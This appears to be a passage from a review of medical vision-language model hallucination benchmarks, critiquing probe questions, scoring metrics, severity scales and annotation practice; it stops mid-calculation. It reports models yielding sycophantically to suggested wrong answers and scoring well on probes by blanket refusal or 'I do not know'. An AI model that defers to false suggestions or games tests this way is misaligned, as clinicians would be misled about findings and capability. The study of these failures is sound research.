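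Questions on which people disagree are more common among models' failures, as are questions with wrong labels. VQA v2, a benchmark of everyday photographs, collects ten human answers to each question and uses the most common one as the official answer. Guo found that for 19% of the questions in a large sample, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. Among the questions that six VLMs all failed, the share was 66%.

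When radiologists disagree about an image, a senior radiologist can always break the tie, and someone must when a patient needs treatment. But in an answer key, a tie-break turns a borderline shadow into a plain "yes" or "no", and a model that gives the other answer is counted as hallucinating. Deleting the disputed items is more honest, but it leaves a benchmark of obvious findings, and we learn little from it about how models behave on the images where doctors most want help.

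A better solution is to keep each expert's reading and group the items they disagree on separately. If one of two competent radiologists sees a faint opacity, a model that mentions it has not made it up, so the item shouldn't count toward the rate of invented findings. The item can still test whether the model expresses doubt, since "possible opacity" is a better answer than a definite yes or no. The model can still hallucinate by reporting something neither radiologist saw, such as a rib fracture.

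## Questions designed to provoke hallucinations

Ordinary questions reveal hallucinations slowly, even with a reliable answer key. If a model invents a finding on 2% of images, 500 questions will produce only about ten hallucinations. Many benchmark builders therefore use probe questions, which lead a model to hallucinate if it relies on the wording instead of the image. However, a model that refuses to answer can pass many of these questions without using the image.

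### Six kinds of probe

Suppose two radiologists agree that a chest X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion and nothing else abnormal. An ordinary multiple-choice question would be "Which abnormality does this X-ray show?", with the options left pleural effusion, pneumothorax, enlarged heart and rib fracture. A benchmark builder can change this question in six ways to provoke hallucinations.

| Probe | What the model receives | Correct response |
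|---|---|---|
| Mismatched image | The same question with a photograph of a retina | The question doesn't fit the image |
| "None of the above" | The same X-ray, with "none of the above" in place of "left pleural effusion" | None of the above |
| False premise | "On which side is the pneumothorax?" | There is no pneumothorax |
| Suggested wrong answer | "A physician chose pneumothorax. Is that correct?" | No, it is a left pleural effusion |
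| Present-and-absent pair | "Is there a pleural effusion?" and, separately, "Is there a pneumothorax?" | Yes to the first, no to the second |
| Minimal edit | "Small left pleural effusion" and, separately, "small right pleural effusion" | The first is true, the second false |

Mismatched images are easy to produce but often easy to detect. If a question about a chest X-ray comes with a retinal image, the model only has to distinguish a retina from a chest. A knee X-ray makes a harder test because it is the same type of image. Another patient's chest X-ray wouldn't work because the question would still make sense, although researchers use that swap to test whether a model uses the image at all.

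"None of the above" is correct only if every other option is false, and benchmark builders can accidentally include a true one when they assemble the options automatically. For MedVH, Gu and colleagues drew many of the options at random from other answers to the same question. One sample item, about the location of a lung opacity, includes both "left basilar area" and "left basal area" as options, which are the same place. If one of these were the reference answer and a program replaced it with "none of the above", the other would still be correct.

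A question with a false premise can lead a model to hallucinate by accepting the premise. If an image shows no pneumothorax, for example, answering either "left" or "right" to "On which side is the pneumothorax?" asserts one that isn't there. In free text, the model has to object unprompted. A multiple-choice version needs an option for objecting, such as "The question contains a clinically incorrect premise", and the model can infer from this option that the premise may be false.

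A prompt can openly suggest a wrong answer, and benchmark builders can vary who suggests it. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes the answer to a superior in some prompts and to a group in others. Timing can matter too. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a text-only study in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic (likely to give in to the user's view) if they came with the question, but less so if they came after the model had answered.

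The difficulty of a present-and-absent pair comes from the scoring, not from misleading questions. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly, so one that always says yes gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs.

A minimal edit changes one clinically important detail and leaves the rest of the statement unchanged. Because the true and false versions have almost the same wording, a model can't tell them apart by style. The benchmark's builder still has to check that the edit made the statement false. For example, if the patient has fluid on both sides, changing "left" to "right" produces another true statement.

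### The first probes for medical images

In *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Kim and Wu (2024) built one of the first sets of questions designed to provoke hallucinations by altering items from VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA. They paired 542 images with nonsensical questions, most of which GPT-3.5 wrote. One question, set "in the far-flung universe of Andromeda", is about "preposterous and absurd components of the eye". In another 817 items they swapped the image for an unrelated one, and in 1,000 they replaced the correct option with "none of the above".

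LLaVA-v1.5-13B did well on nonsense questions (77.9%) and swapped images (79.7%), but got only 8.7% on "none of the above", far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This may be because, in the published examples, the correct option for the nonsense question and the swapped image is "I do not know", which the "none of the above" example doesn't offer. Wu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA is less prone to hallucination than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 72.9%, 72.4% and 44.4% on the same three tests. But LLaVA may tend to choose "I do not know" whatever the question, and the benchmark can't rule this out because it has no ordinary questions with that option.

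The effect of the instructions supports the same conclusion. When Wu and colleagues' only instruction to LLaVA was to answer with a letter, it averaged 24.4% across the three types. Adding a sentence asking it not to share false information if it didn't know the answer raised the average to 55.4%. The images were the same, so the added sentence probably made the model more likely to decline. Across all the prompts they tried, the average ranged from 8.5% to 55.4%.

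Some of the lowest scores result from the format of the answers, not from hallucination. Wu and colleagues read only the first token of each output, roughly a word or part of one, and LLaVA-Med often began with "The" instead of an answer letter. On the nonsense questions, 538 of its 542 outputs were unusable and so were counted as wrong.

Gu and colleagues' MedVH, which also first appeared in 2024, added a baseline of ordinary questions. It has five tasks, three of which use multiple-choice questions with a wrong image, a "none of the above" option or a false premise. In the fourth, the model reviews a wrong answer supposedly given by a physician, and in the fifth it writes a report on a chest X-ray. The first four tasks have 500 questions each, and the fifth has 200 X-rays. Med-HallMark, another benchmark from 2024, includes counterfactual questions that play a similar role.

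For the multiple-choice probes, Gu and colleagues combine the accuracy on the probe, *a*, with the accuracy on ordinary questions, *b*, in a harmonic mean:

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

GPT-4V recognised 97.8% of the wrong images but answered only 24.4% of the matching ordinary questions correctly, which gives

(2 × 0.978 × 0.244) / (0.978 + 0.244) = 0.391.

The arithmetic mean would be 0.611. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for poor image reading by rejecting mismatches. A model that rejects every question would score 0, provided that the ordinary questions also offer the option to reject. If they don't, the model has to pick a real answer on them, and its tendency to reject everything goes undetected.

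The combined score also discards information readers need. A model with 60% accuracy on the probe and 29% on ordinary questions would get the same 0.391 as GPT-4V, although it would miss 40% of the wrong images and GPT-4V missed 2%. It is better to publish both accuracies.

Gu and colleagues scored the written reports with the usual CHAIR metric, which counts diseases, and with a second version that counts sentences. LLaVA scored 76.0% on the first and 0.1% on the second, so its reports must have rarely named a disease and usually been wrong when they did. On the sentence measure alone, LLaVA would look like the safest of the seven models. On the disease measure, CheXagent had the lowest share of unsupported diseases, 46.1%.

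### Pairs that a constant answer can't win

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProbMed, which has 57,132 yes-or-no questions on 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For journal figures, GPT-4 extracted the findings and their locations from the captions. For chest X-rays from a hospital collection, a program worked out the locations from boxes around the abnormalities. Each true finding produced a question with the answer yes. To make a question with the answer no, the program picked another organ, type of scan, condition or position at random.

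Yan and colleagues had a medical postdoc and a medical graduate student check 1,090 of the questions, and 97.8% were correct. The error rate is fairly low, but each pair contains two questions, so about 4% of pairs could have a fault. Questions about randomly chosen conditions are the most likely to be wrong, because the captions may not rule those conditions out.

GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 55.6% when it had to get the matching questions right together. Yan and colleagues treat drops like this as a sign of vulnerability to adversarial questions, but most of this drop can be explained by scoring the questions together. A model that is right 76.3% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get both questions in a pair right 0.763 × 0.763 = 58.2% of the time. GPT-4o was only slightly below that, and some of ProbMed's sets have more than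 two questions, which makes it even harder to get the whole set right.

LLaVA-v1 answered 55.8% of individual questions correctly. If its errors were unrelated, it would have answered both questions correctly in about 31% of pairs, but it did so in only 19.3%. On questions about conditions in brain CT scans, it answered 46.6% of individual questions correctly but never got a whole set right. A model that says yes to nearly everything would produce this pattern.

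Yan and colleagues also separated errors in which a model accepted a false finding from those in which it denied a real one. When Gemini Pro erred on questions about conditions, it accepted a false condition 59.7% of the time and denied a real one 39.0%. Only the first kind of error would count as inventing disease. GPT-4V's errors on these questions were more often denials of real conditions (51.7%) than acceptances of false ones (42.1%).

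Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *MediConfusion*, reversed the design by keeping the question the same and changing the image. They searched a radiology collection for pairs of images that look clearly different but that an image encoder trained on biomedical figures represents almost identically. GPT-4 read the two captions and wrote a question with two options, one correct for each image. A radiologist scored every question from 1 to 10 and corrected the wording. The team kept a pair only if both questions scored at least 5. The final set has 352 questions in 176 pairs.

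A model that ignores the images gives the same answer to both questions in a pair and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 29.6%, and GPT-4o got 18.8%.

GPT-4o's results do not show that its answers were less informed than random guesses. Sepehri and colleagues also report how often each model gave the same answer for both images, which allows a full breakdown of GPT-4o's results.

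| GPT-4o's answers to the two images | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer, so one right and one wrong | 132 |
| Different answers, both right | 33 |
| Different answers, both wrong | 11 |

When GPT-4o changed its answer, it was right three times as often as it was wrong. Its main fault was keeping the same answer when the image changed. The 18.8% figure also doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o would tell two typical scans apart, because the builders selected images that they expected models to confuse.

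### When refusing looks like skill

A model that can't read images could still score 100% on a benchmark made up entirely of "none of the above" probes by picking that option every time. It could also score 100% on a set of mismatched images by rejecting every question.

LLaVA scored 47.8% on MedVH's "none of the above" task, the highest of six models and well above CheXagent's 25.8%. But on ordinary questions, LLaVA scored 28.0% and CheXagent scored 45.8%. Gu and colleagues found out why by replacing options such as "This is not a suitable question for the image" with "None of the above" in the wrong-image and false-premise tasks. LLaVA's accuracy rose markedly, although the images and questions hadn't changed. GPT-4V's accuracy fell, which is reasonable, since "none of the above" doesn't quite mean that the question is unsuitable.

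Questions that suggest a wrong answer have the opposite weakness, because a model that rejects every suggestion passes them all. Suggesting the correct answer as well controls for this. The next table gives the share of suggestions that each model rejected in MedVH.

| Model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 96.4% | 76.8% | 19.6 |
| MiniGPT | 93.8% | 95.0% | −1.2 |
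| GPT-4V | 74.6% | 53.4% | 21.2 |
| LLaVA | 56.2% | 50.4% | 5.8 |
| LLM-CXR | 37.6% | 31.0% | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-Med | 30.8% | 54.0% | −23.2 |

MiniGPT rejected correct suggestions as often as wrong ones, so its second-place result on wrong suggestions alone doesn't show that it could tell them apart. GPT-4V distinguished best between correct and wrong suggestions, but it still rejected more than half of the correct ones.

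Tests that ask models to spot a mismatch also need items without one. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) shows models a grid of four or nine images and asks which one doesn't belong, for example because it shows the wrong body part or is upside down. In 705 of the 1,880 tasks, all the images belong together. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 68.9% of the tasks with an odd image but on only 2.9% of those without one, so it almost always picked an odd image even when there was none. The human expert scored 89.4% and 95.7%, respectively.

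The answer format can also distort these results. When Khan and colleagues asked for the position of the odd image, MedGemma 1.5 was right 86.1% of the time in the open format and 23.6% in the multiple-choice format. Testing only one format would have placed it among either the best models or the worst, depending on which was used.

Gurram (2026) points out in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* that even a correct "no" to a question about an absent finding may come from the question's wording. To test for this, Gurram edits the image and keeps the question the same. One version erases the lesion and uses software to fill the gap with plausible tissue. The control version erases a patch of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The score is the share of erased-lesion images on which the model denies the finding or refers the case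 to a human, minus the same share for the control images.

If a model denies the lesion or refers the case for 55% of the images with the lesion erased and 15% of those with it intact, its score is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. A model that always denies a lesion scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always claims a lesion scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that says "no" whenever it detects signs of editing also scores about 0, because both versions of the image have them.

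Gurram tested nine leading models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They still reported seeing between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions, and their scores ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. Some of these reports may have been correct, because the erasures didn't always work. Two trainee physicians who didn't know which images had been edited reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Their readings suggest that the erasures worked in colonoscopy images, where the leading models reported seeing 45% of the erased polyps.

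### Probes across five kinds of image

MedVH covers only chest X-rays. Cao and Peng's Multi-Med benchmark, from November 2026, adds CT, MRI, ECGs and pathology. They tested ten models on its 1,000 items, 250 of each question type.

| Question type | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 22.8% | 64.8% |
| Mismatched image | 64.8% | 4.4% | 99.2% |
| False premise | 45.9% | 0.0% | 92.0% |
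| Suggested wrong answer | 15.8% | 0.8% | 38.0% |

The models' scores on mismatched images and false premises vary so much that almost no model is close to the mean. All ten models had difficulty with questions that included a wrong suggested answer. Qwen2-VL-2B answered 51.2% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 0.8% of those with a wrong suggestion. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model must have been following the suggestions. However, none of the suggestions in Multi-Med are correct, so a future model could score 100% by rejecting every one.

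Cao and Peng write that they verified every question and its options individually, but they name no clinicians, and they used generative AI to help rewrite some of the questions. This matters especially for false premises, because someone has to look at the image to confirm that the premise is false. The only commercial model tested is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the others are open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the 15.8% is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

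The overall scores also make ECGs look easier for these models than they are, because the mix of question types differs between ECGs and pathology images. Questions that suggest a wrong answer, the hardest type, make up 29% of the pathology items but only 16% of the ECG items. If the type of image made no difference, this mix would give a mean accuracy of about 48% on ECGs and 42% on pathology. The actual figures were 42.6% and 40.4%.

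### Single-word edits

The most careful test of subtle differences, built by Zou and colleagues in October 2026, is much smaller. It contains 100 true phrases about medical images and 100 false ones, each made by editing a true phrase. The edits swapped left and right, added or removed a negation, changed the severity or replaced one finding with another. The team kept an edited phrase only if it was still plausible and the image no longer supported it. Two clinicians reviewed all 200 phrases against the images.

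Zou and colleagues used the set to test hallucination detectors, not VLMs. Their own detector did best. Given a random false phrase and a random true one, it would rate the false one as riskier about 80% of the time for phrases from reports and 82% for phrases from answers to questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The same phrases would also make a good test for VLMs. A benchmark builder could ask a model separately whether the image supports the true phrase and whether it supports the edited one, and give credit only if both answers are correct.

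With 100 pairs, the results would be imprecise. A model that got 80 pairs right could have a true rate from about 71% to 87%, and results for a single kind of edit, such as swapping left and right, would be even less precise.

### Real images that contradict expectations

A question can provoke hallucinations without any misleading text. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as a six-fingered hand or fused kidneys, and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The questions are simple and neutral, such as which side of the patient's body the tip of the heart is on. It is on the left in most people, but on the right in people with mirror-image organs.

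The 25 models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy, where GPT-5 did best with 43.9%. Three medical students scored 91.2% on typical anatomy and 83.0% on unusual anatomy, so the unusual images weren't much harder to read.

Mayer and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the textbook answer for an unusual image, because accuracy alone wouldn't show why the models failed. GPT-5 did this 49.1% of the time, which accounts for most of its errors. Across the models, 96% of the answers about fused kidneys reported two separate kidneys. Telling models that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of the eight models tested. When "Unsure" was an option, the leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

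This benchmark also needs controls for response bias. In a small follow-up, Mayer and colleagues asked what a doctor should do next, and three models did much better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy. They tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for the unusual cases and wrong for the typical ones. Without the matched typical images, this tendency would have looked like an improved ability to recognise unusual anatomy.

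### Do traps measure the errors of ordinary use?

Probes that use the wrong X-ray or a nonsensical question, such as one about the universe of Andromeda, don't resemble ordinary use, where a doctor uploads the right X-ray and asks a sensible question. Critics can therefore argue that these probes measure how readily a model follows misleading text rather than how often it invents findings in ordinary use.

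The evidence partly supports this objection. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which uses everyday photographs, models averaged 97.4% on plain questions about whether an object was present but 72.8% on questions with a false premise. The models could evidently recognise the objects, so the false premise probably caused most of the extra errors. Small changes to the text can also remove errors. Gu and colleagues found that five of six models resisted wrong suggestions better when the prompt attributed them to a medical student and warned that they might be incorrect.

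A model that handles trap questions well may still hallucinate on ordinary tasks. GPT-4V recognised nearly all of MedVH's wrong images, but 66.5% of the diseases it mentioned in ordinary reports were unsupported.

One defense of these questions is that misleading text is part of ordinary use. Referrals often name a suspected diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and a tired doctor may ask about the left lung when the problem is in the right. Gu and colleagues note that patients may upload the wrong image, though physicians are less likely to. Khan and colleagues point out that clinicians check the body part and the view before they interpret a scan, so a model that works without supervision would have to do the same. This argument supports testing models with false premises, suggested answers and mismatched images, but it gives little reason to test them with nonsense questions.

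A second reply is that models make similar errors when the question isn't misleading. Mayer and colleagues' questions contain no false claim, and Gurram asks ordinary questions like "Is there a polyp?" Models still described what such images usually show instead of what was in the image. These results show that the weakness is real, but both benchmarks use rare or edited images, so they can't measure how often it causes errors in a normal clinic.

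Defenders of probes need evidence that models that fall for them also invent more findings in tasks without a trap. MedVH offers a little evidence of this. Six of the models it tested did both the wrong-image probe and the report-writing task, and the rank correlation between resisting the probe and avoiding unsupported diseases in reports is 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is the same for the false-premise probe. But six models are far too few to settle the question, and the correlation may only reflect that some models are better at everything.

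To test whether results on these probes predict hallucinations in ordinary descriptions, researchers would need to give several dozen models the same X-rays twice, once with the probes and once with a plain request for a description, and have radiologists count the unsupported statements in the descriptions. Until someone does this, an accuracy of 15.8% on suggested wrong answers shows only that models usually accepted a false claim when the prompt suggested it, not that they hallucinate on 84% of patients.

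## Sorting wrong answers into error categories

A single hallucination rate counts calling an MRI scan a CT scan the same as reporting a pneumothorax in a healthy patient, although only the second error could lead a doctor to put a tube into someone's chest. A model with a lower rate can therefore make dangerous errors more often. In Wang and Li's HalluCXR benchmark, a keyword search found hallucinations in 67.1% of LLaVA-NeXT's outputs and 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but a model judge found clinically dangerous hallucinations in 74.7% and 43.0%, respectively.

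LLaVA-NeXT's rate of dangerous hallucinations is higher than its overall hallucination rate because the two were measured differently. The keyword search used for the overall rate counts only invented and omitted findings, while the judge used for severity also counts errors such as a wrong location. Any severity figure therefore depends on how the builders define their categories and on who applies them.

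### Med-HallMark's severity levels

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced Med-HallMark, an early benchmark that grades hallucinations by severity. Of its 7,341 samples, 2,871 are ordinary questions and 1,320 have a false premise. Another 1,350 begin with a phrase meant to lower the model's confidence, such as a reminder that its medical training is incomplete. The remaining 1,800 are requests to describe a chest X-ray.

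Three doctors assigned each hallucination to one of five levels, and a lead doctor settled disagreements. The benchmark's metric, the MediHall Score, gives each level a weight.

| Level | Weight | Typical error | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.0 | Inventing disease on a normal image, or naming the wrong organ | Calling a scan of the neck a scan of the pelvis |
| Critical | 0.2 | Naming the wrong disease, or inventing another one on an abnormal image | Listing sarcoidosis, lymphoma and tuberculosis when the image shows lung cancer |
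| Attribute | 0.4 | Wrong size, shape, location or number | Placing a brain lesion in the wrong lobe |
| Prompt-induced | 0.6 | Going along with a misleading question | Not pointing out that a chest X-ray shows no kidneys |
| Minor | 0.8 | Wrong scan type or imaging plane | Calling a T2-weighted MRI scan T1-weighted |
| Correct | 1.0 | None | |

An answer gets the weight of its level, and a report gets the average weight of its sentences. Only four of the weights occur in reports, because the builders rule out minor and prompt-induced errors when all the images are chest X-rays and the prompts are neutral, as they are here.

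Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion and nothing else abnormal, and a model writes four sentences about it.

| Sentence | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "The heart is normal in size." | Correct | 1.0 |
| "There is a small right pleural effusion." | Attribute | 0.4 |
| "There is a nodule in the left upper lobe." | Critical | 0.2 |
| "There is no pneumothorax." | Correct | 1.0 |

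The score is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.65. If the model adds four true but uninformative sentences, such as "The ribs are visible", the score rises to 6.6 / 8 = 0.825, although the errors are still there. Something similar probably happened in the published results, where MiniGPT-4 had the highest score for reports, 0.88, but answered only 9% of the questions correctly. The paper acknowledges that vague reports score well and argues that a vague sentence is not a hallucination. That is reasonable, but it means the score should be reported with a measure of recall.

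The weights are evenly spaced, with no clinical argument for the spacing. One catastrophic error lowers the score as much as five minor ones, so a model that invents disease in two of ten healthy patients scores 0.80, the same as a model that gets the scan type wrong for all ten. Small changes to the weights can also reverse a ranking. A model with 10 catastrophic errors in 100 answers scores 0.90 and ranks above a model with 20 attribute errors, which scores 0.88. If attribute errors had a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the second model would score 0.92 and rank higher.

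The weights barely affected the ranking. BLIP2 answered 27% of the questions correctly and had a MediHall Score of 0.52. If its correct answers all scored 1.0, its wrong answers averaged (0.52 − 0.27) / 0.73 = 0.34. The same calculation for the other 11 models gives averages between 0.32 and 0.37, so ranking the models by accuracy would have produced almost the same order. The models' mistakes may have been equally serious, but an average of 0.35 could come from many attribute errors or from a mixture of catastrophic and minor ones. We would need the counts at each level to tell which.

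A bigger problem is that "prompt-induced" describes the cause of an error, not its severity. A model that invents a pneumothorax on a normal X-ray after a neutral question scores 0.0. If the question mentions "the pneumothorax" and the model goes along with it, the model scores 0.6, even though the doctor reads the same false statement. The other levels depend on the kind of error more than on its consequences. Naming the wrong side scores 0.4 whether the finding is a pneumothorax that a doctor is about to drain or a healed rib fracture. The levels also overlap. The definitions class omissions as critical, but the published examples of catastrophic errors include failures to see an aortic aneurysm and a pneumothorax.

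Another weakness is that the doctors produced the reference answers to the ordinary questions by correcting drafts from LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM, and a plausible draft could have swayed them. The builders also made the confidence-lowering questions only from questions that LLaVA-Med had answered correctly, which gives related models an advantage. Across all the questions, a version of LLaVA-Med fine-tuned on SLAKE scored 0.59 and BLIP2 scored 0.52. The gap was wider on reworded questions that the original LLaVA-Med had answered correctly, where they scored 0.72 and 0.59.

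### HalluCXR: grading type and severity separately

HalluCXR (Wang and Li, May 2026) gives each hallucination a type and a separate severity score from 1 (minor) to 3 (dangerous). Six models each described 856 chest X-rays, answered a yes-or-no question about each image and suggested possible diagnoses, producing 15,408 outputs.

| Type | Possible severity | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | 1–3 | 22,560 |
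| Omitted finding | 1–3 | 13,542 |
| Reasoning error | 2–3 | 2,921 |
| Overstated or understated severity | 1–2 | 1,888 |
| Invented detail | 1–3 | 1,311 |
| Wrong location | 2–3 | 1,299 |
| Generic template text | 1–2 | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | 1–2 | 149 |

This works better than a single list of levels because an error's type no longer fully determines its severity. Some of the limits are still questionable. For example, an understatement can never be rated dangerous, even though calling a large pneumothorax "small" could delay treatment.

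The types also help developers decide what to fix. LLaVA-NeXT produced 67% of the template text, and InternVL2 produced 44% of the location errors. GPT-5.1 can't be compared on these types because Wang and Li used it as a second judge. To avoid having it grade itself, they checked its outputs only with the keyword search. They were less strict with Gemini, the main judge, which graded the outputs of Gemini 3 Flash.

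Wang and Li found the most severe hallucinations on normal X-rays. The severity-3 share was 51.9% for normal images, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% for the three groups of abnormal images. They suggest that the training data contains too many abnormal reports, which biases models toward reporting disease.

The grading rules may explain part of this result. Wang and Li's example of a severity-3 error is inventing a pneumothorax on a normal image, and their example of severity 2 is putting a real finding on the wrong side. A normal image has no real findings to misplace, so more of the errors on it will be invented findings. One of the three prompts also asks for possible diagnoses even when the patient has no visible disease.

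Another of their measures is the share of outputs with at least one severe hallucination. Across the six models, this averaged 57.8% on normal images and 64.6% on images with a single finding. Only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest rate on normal images. The data therefore support the claim that an error on a normal image is more likely to receive the top severity grade, but not that dangerous errors are most common on normal images.

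To validate their methods, Wang and Li compared them with human labels for 250 outputs. The annotators were two co-authors with clinical informatics training, and the paper has only two authors, so Wang and Li labelled the outputs themselves. They call the labels expert annotations but mention no radiologist. The keyword search agreed closely with their labels (kappa = 0.870). Informatics training is probably enough to check whether a text mentions a finding that the reference lacks, but deciding whether an error would lead to the wrong treatment requires a clinician.

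### Sorting by reasoning stage

MedHEval's three types describe where support for an answer fails, but MedHEval assigns them to questions in advance. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the failure in the model's own output. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 7,031 items from VQA-RAD, PathVQA and two newer sets, MedFrameQA and MedXpertQA. For each item, the model writes a description of the image (visual recognition), then the relevant medical facts (knowledge recall), and finally an argument that leads to an answer (reasoning integration).

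Errors in a model's description of the image can cause errors later in its output, so Yang and colleagues replace parts of the output with reference text and have the model continue from there. They measure visual hallucinations in the model's own description, and knowledge hallucinations in what it writes after receiving a reference description. To measure reasoning hallucinations, they supply both the reference description and the reference facts.

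One item shows the hip X-ray of a teenager injured in a track competition and asks which muscle was responsible. The X-ray shows a fragment torn from the pelvis where the rectus femoris, a thigh muscle, attaches. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture of the femoral neck and chose the gluteus medius. It gave the same wrong answer when it received the correct facts about muscle attachments, because it still relied on its wrong description of the fracture. When it received both those facts and the reference description of the X-ray, it answered correctly.

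The following table averages the results of the 11 models tested. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the models gained from the reference text.

| Source | Visual hallucinations | Knowledge hallucinations | Reasoning hallucinations | Gain from description | Gain from facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 42.9% | 13.7% | 6.0% | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| PathVQA | 45.6% | 18.6% | 5.2% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
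| MedFrameQA | 48.9% | 22.9% | 14.2% | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 60.8% | 43.1% | 13.0% | 13.8 | 33.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest overall rates, at 25.8% for visual, 4.0% for knowledge and 2.3% for reasoning hallucinations.

Sorting errors by stage reveals errors that accuracy does not measure. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 21.4% of the questions incorrectly but hallucinated in 47.8% of its image descriptions, so at least 26.4% of its outputs combined a correct answer with a false description.

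Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, but their method makes this result likely. When they measure reasoning, the model already has a description and a set of facts that both point to the right answer. A description of a whole image also contains more claims that could be false than a short argument does.

The reference text is the weakest part of the benchmark. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote all of it, and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from the same family, filtered it. The filter checked that all three parts were present and that the text supported the correct answer without contradicting it. Neither check establishes that the description matches the image. Such a filter would have let through many of the flawed image descriptions that physicians in Jin and colleagues' study found behind GPT-4V's correct answers.

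The filter also affects the gains in accuracy, because it kept only text that supports the right answer and the reference facts can therefore act as a hint. For the hip injury, the facts list where each muscle in the options attaches, and the reference description names the exact spot of the fracture, so the model only has to match the two. The 33.4-point gain on MedXpertQA may therefore overstate how often missing knowledge caused the original error. Two controls would be useful, one that supplies true but irrelevant facts and one that reruns the model without replacing anything, since its outputs vary between runs.

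Qwen3.5-27B also judged the hallucinations, and seven of the 11 models tested belong to the Qwen family. Gemini 3 Flash still came first, so any bias toward Qwen models wasn't strong enough to put one of them at the top, but it could have affected the lower rankings. Several of the benchmark's builders work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

The paper's appendices describe one human check, in which two annotators with medical backgrounds, both from the builders' own research group, independently labelled a 10% sample of the benchmark. They agreed with the judge on 89.7% to 91.7% of the stage labels, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (91.0% to 93.2%). This is good evidence that the judge applies the categories as these two people would, but it doesn't show that the reference text is correct, and Yang and colleagues report no expert review of that text. If the annotators relied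 on it as the judge did, errors in it could have led them all to the same wrong labels.

*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) avoids model-written reasoning by building the error category into each item. It uses 12,500 PET/CT studies, which combine a CT scan with a map of metabolic activity, mostly to look for cancer. The benchmark divides diagnosis into locating the anatomy, finding lesions, describing them and naming the disease. For each step, the builders take a clinician-verified statement and sometimes make it false, for example by changing a lesion's measurements. The model must decide whether the statement fits the image.

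The benchmark doesn't need a judge because its builders know which step each false statement belongs to. But it tests whether models recognise hallucinations, not how often they produce them. About 97% of its million image-statement pairs belong to the anatomy step, which is also the easiest. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.98 on that step. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall, the share of false statements that the model flags.) It scored 0.69 for describing lesions and 0.71 for naming the disease. Half of the statements in those two steps are false, so a model that flagged every statement would score 0.67.

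### Training annotators and settling disagreements

Annotators need categories they can tell apart. *ERVQA* (Ray, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions about photographs of hospital scenes, defines eight error types: reasoning, medical fact, perception, consistency, relevance, language, hallucination and overconfidence. Medical experts received these definitions with each image, question and answer, and marked every type that applied. They labelled 372 answers from two commercial models and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78.

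Experts can agree well on categories that overlap. Of the answers that the experts marked as hallucinations, 91.55% also had a perception error. This overlap is expected, since a model that reports a ventilator that isn't there has both misread the photograph and made something up. Most of the factual errors would also be hallucinations under the definition most medical benchmarks use. Counting only the answers marked "hallucination" would therefore understate the hallucination rate, and adding up the eight types would count many errors several times.

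A simpler method would be to ask annotators a fixed series of questions about each statement. Does the evidence support it? If not, is the error about the presence of a finding, its location, its size or a medical fact? What could happen if a doctor believed the statement? Did the prompt suggest it? Recording the answers separately would show that an error is dangerous even when it falls into a category like Med-HallMark's "prompt-induced". Annotators could practise on the same few dozen outputs, compare their answers and clarify the guide before starting the real set.

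The wording of the guide also affects what annotators find. In their September 2026 study of chatbots' written answers, Cecil and Freedman told the first group of annotators to expect most sections to be accurate and said they needn't check citations. The medical experts who later reviewed disputed sections could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. Some of the errors the first group missed were therefore outside its instructions.

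A typical first-round annotator found only 21% of the errors in the reference that included the experts' decisions. Medical professionals did worst, at 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the groups saw different sections, but only the students and researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer. Many of the missed errors were serious. The reviewing experts found a major error in 35% of their initial judgements of sections that at least one annotator or model had passed.

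A majority vote makes this problem worse. Suppose three annotators each have a 21% chance of noticing an error, independently of one another. The chance that at least two notice it is

3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ = 0.11,

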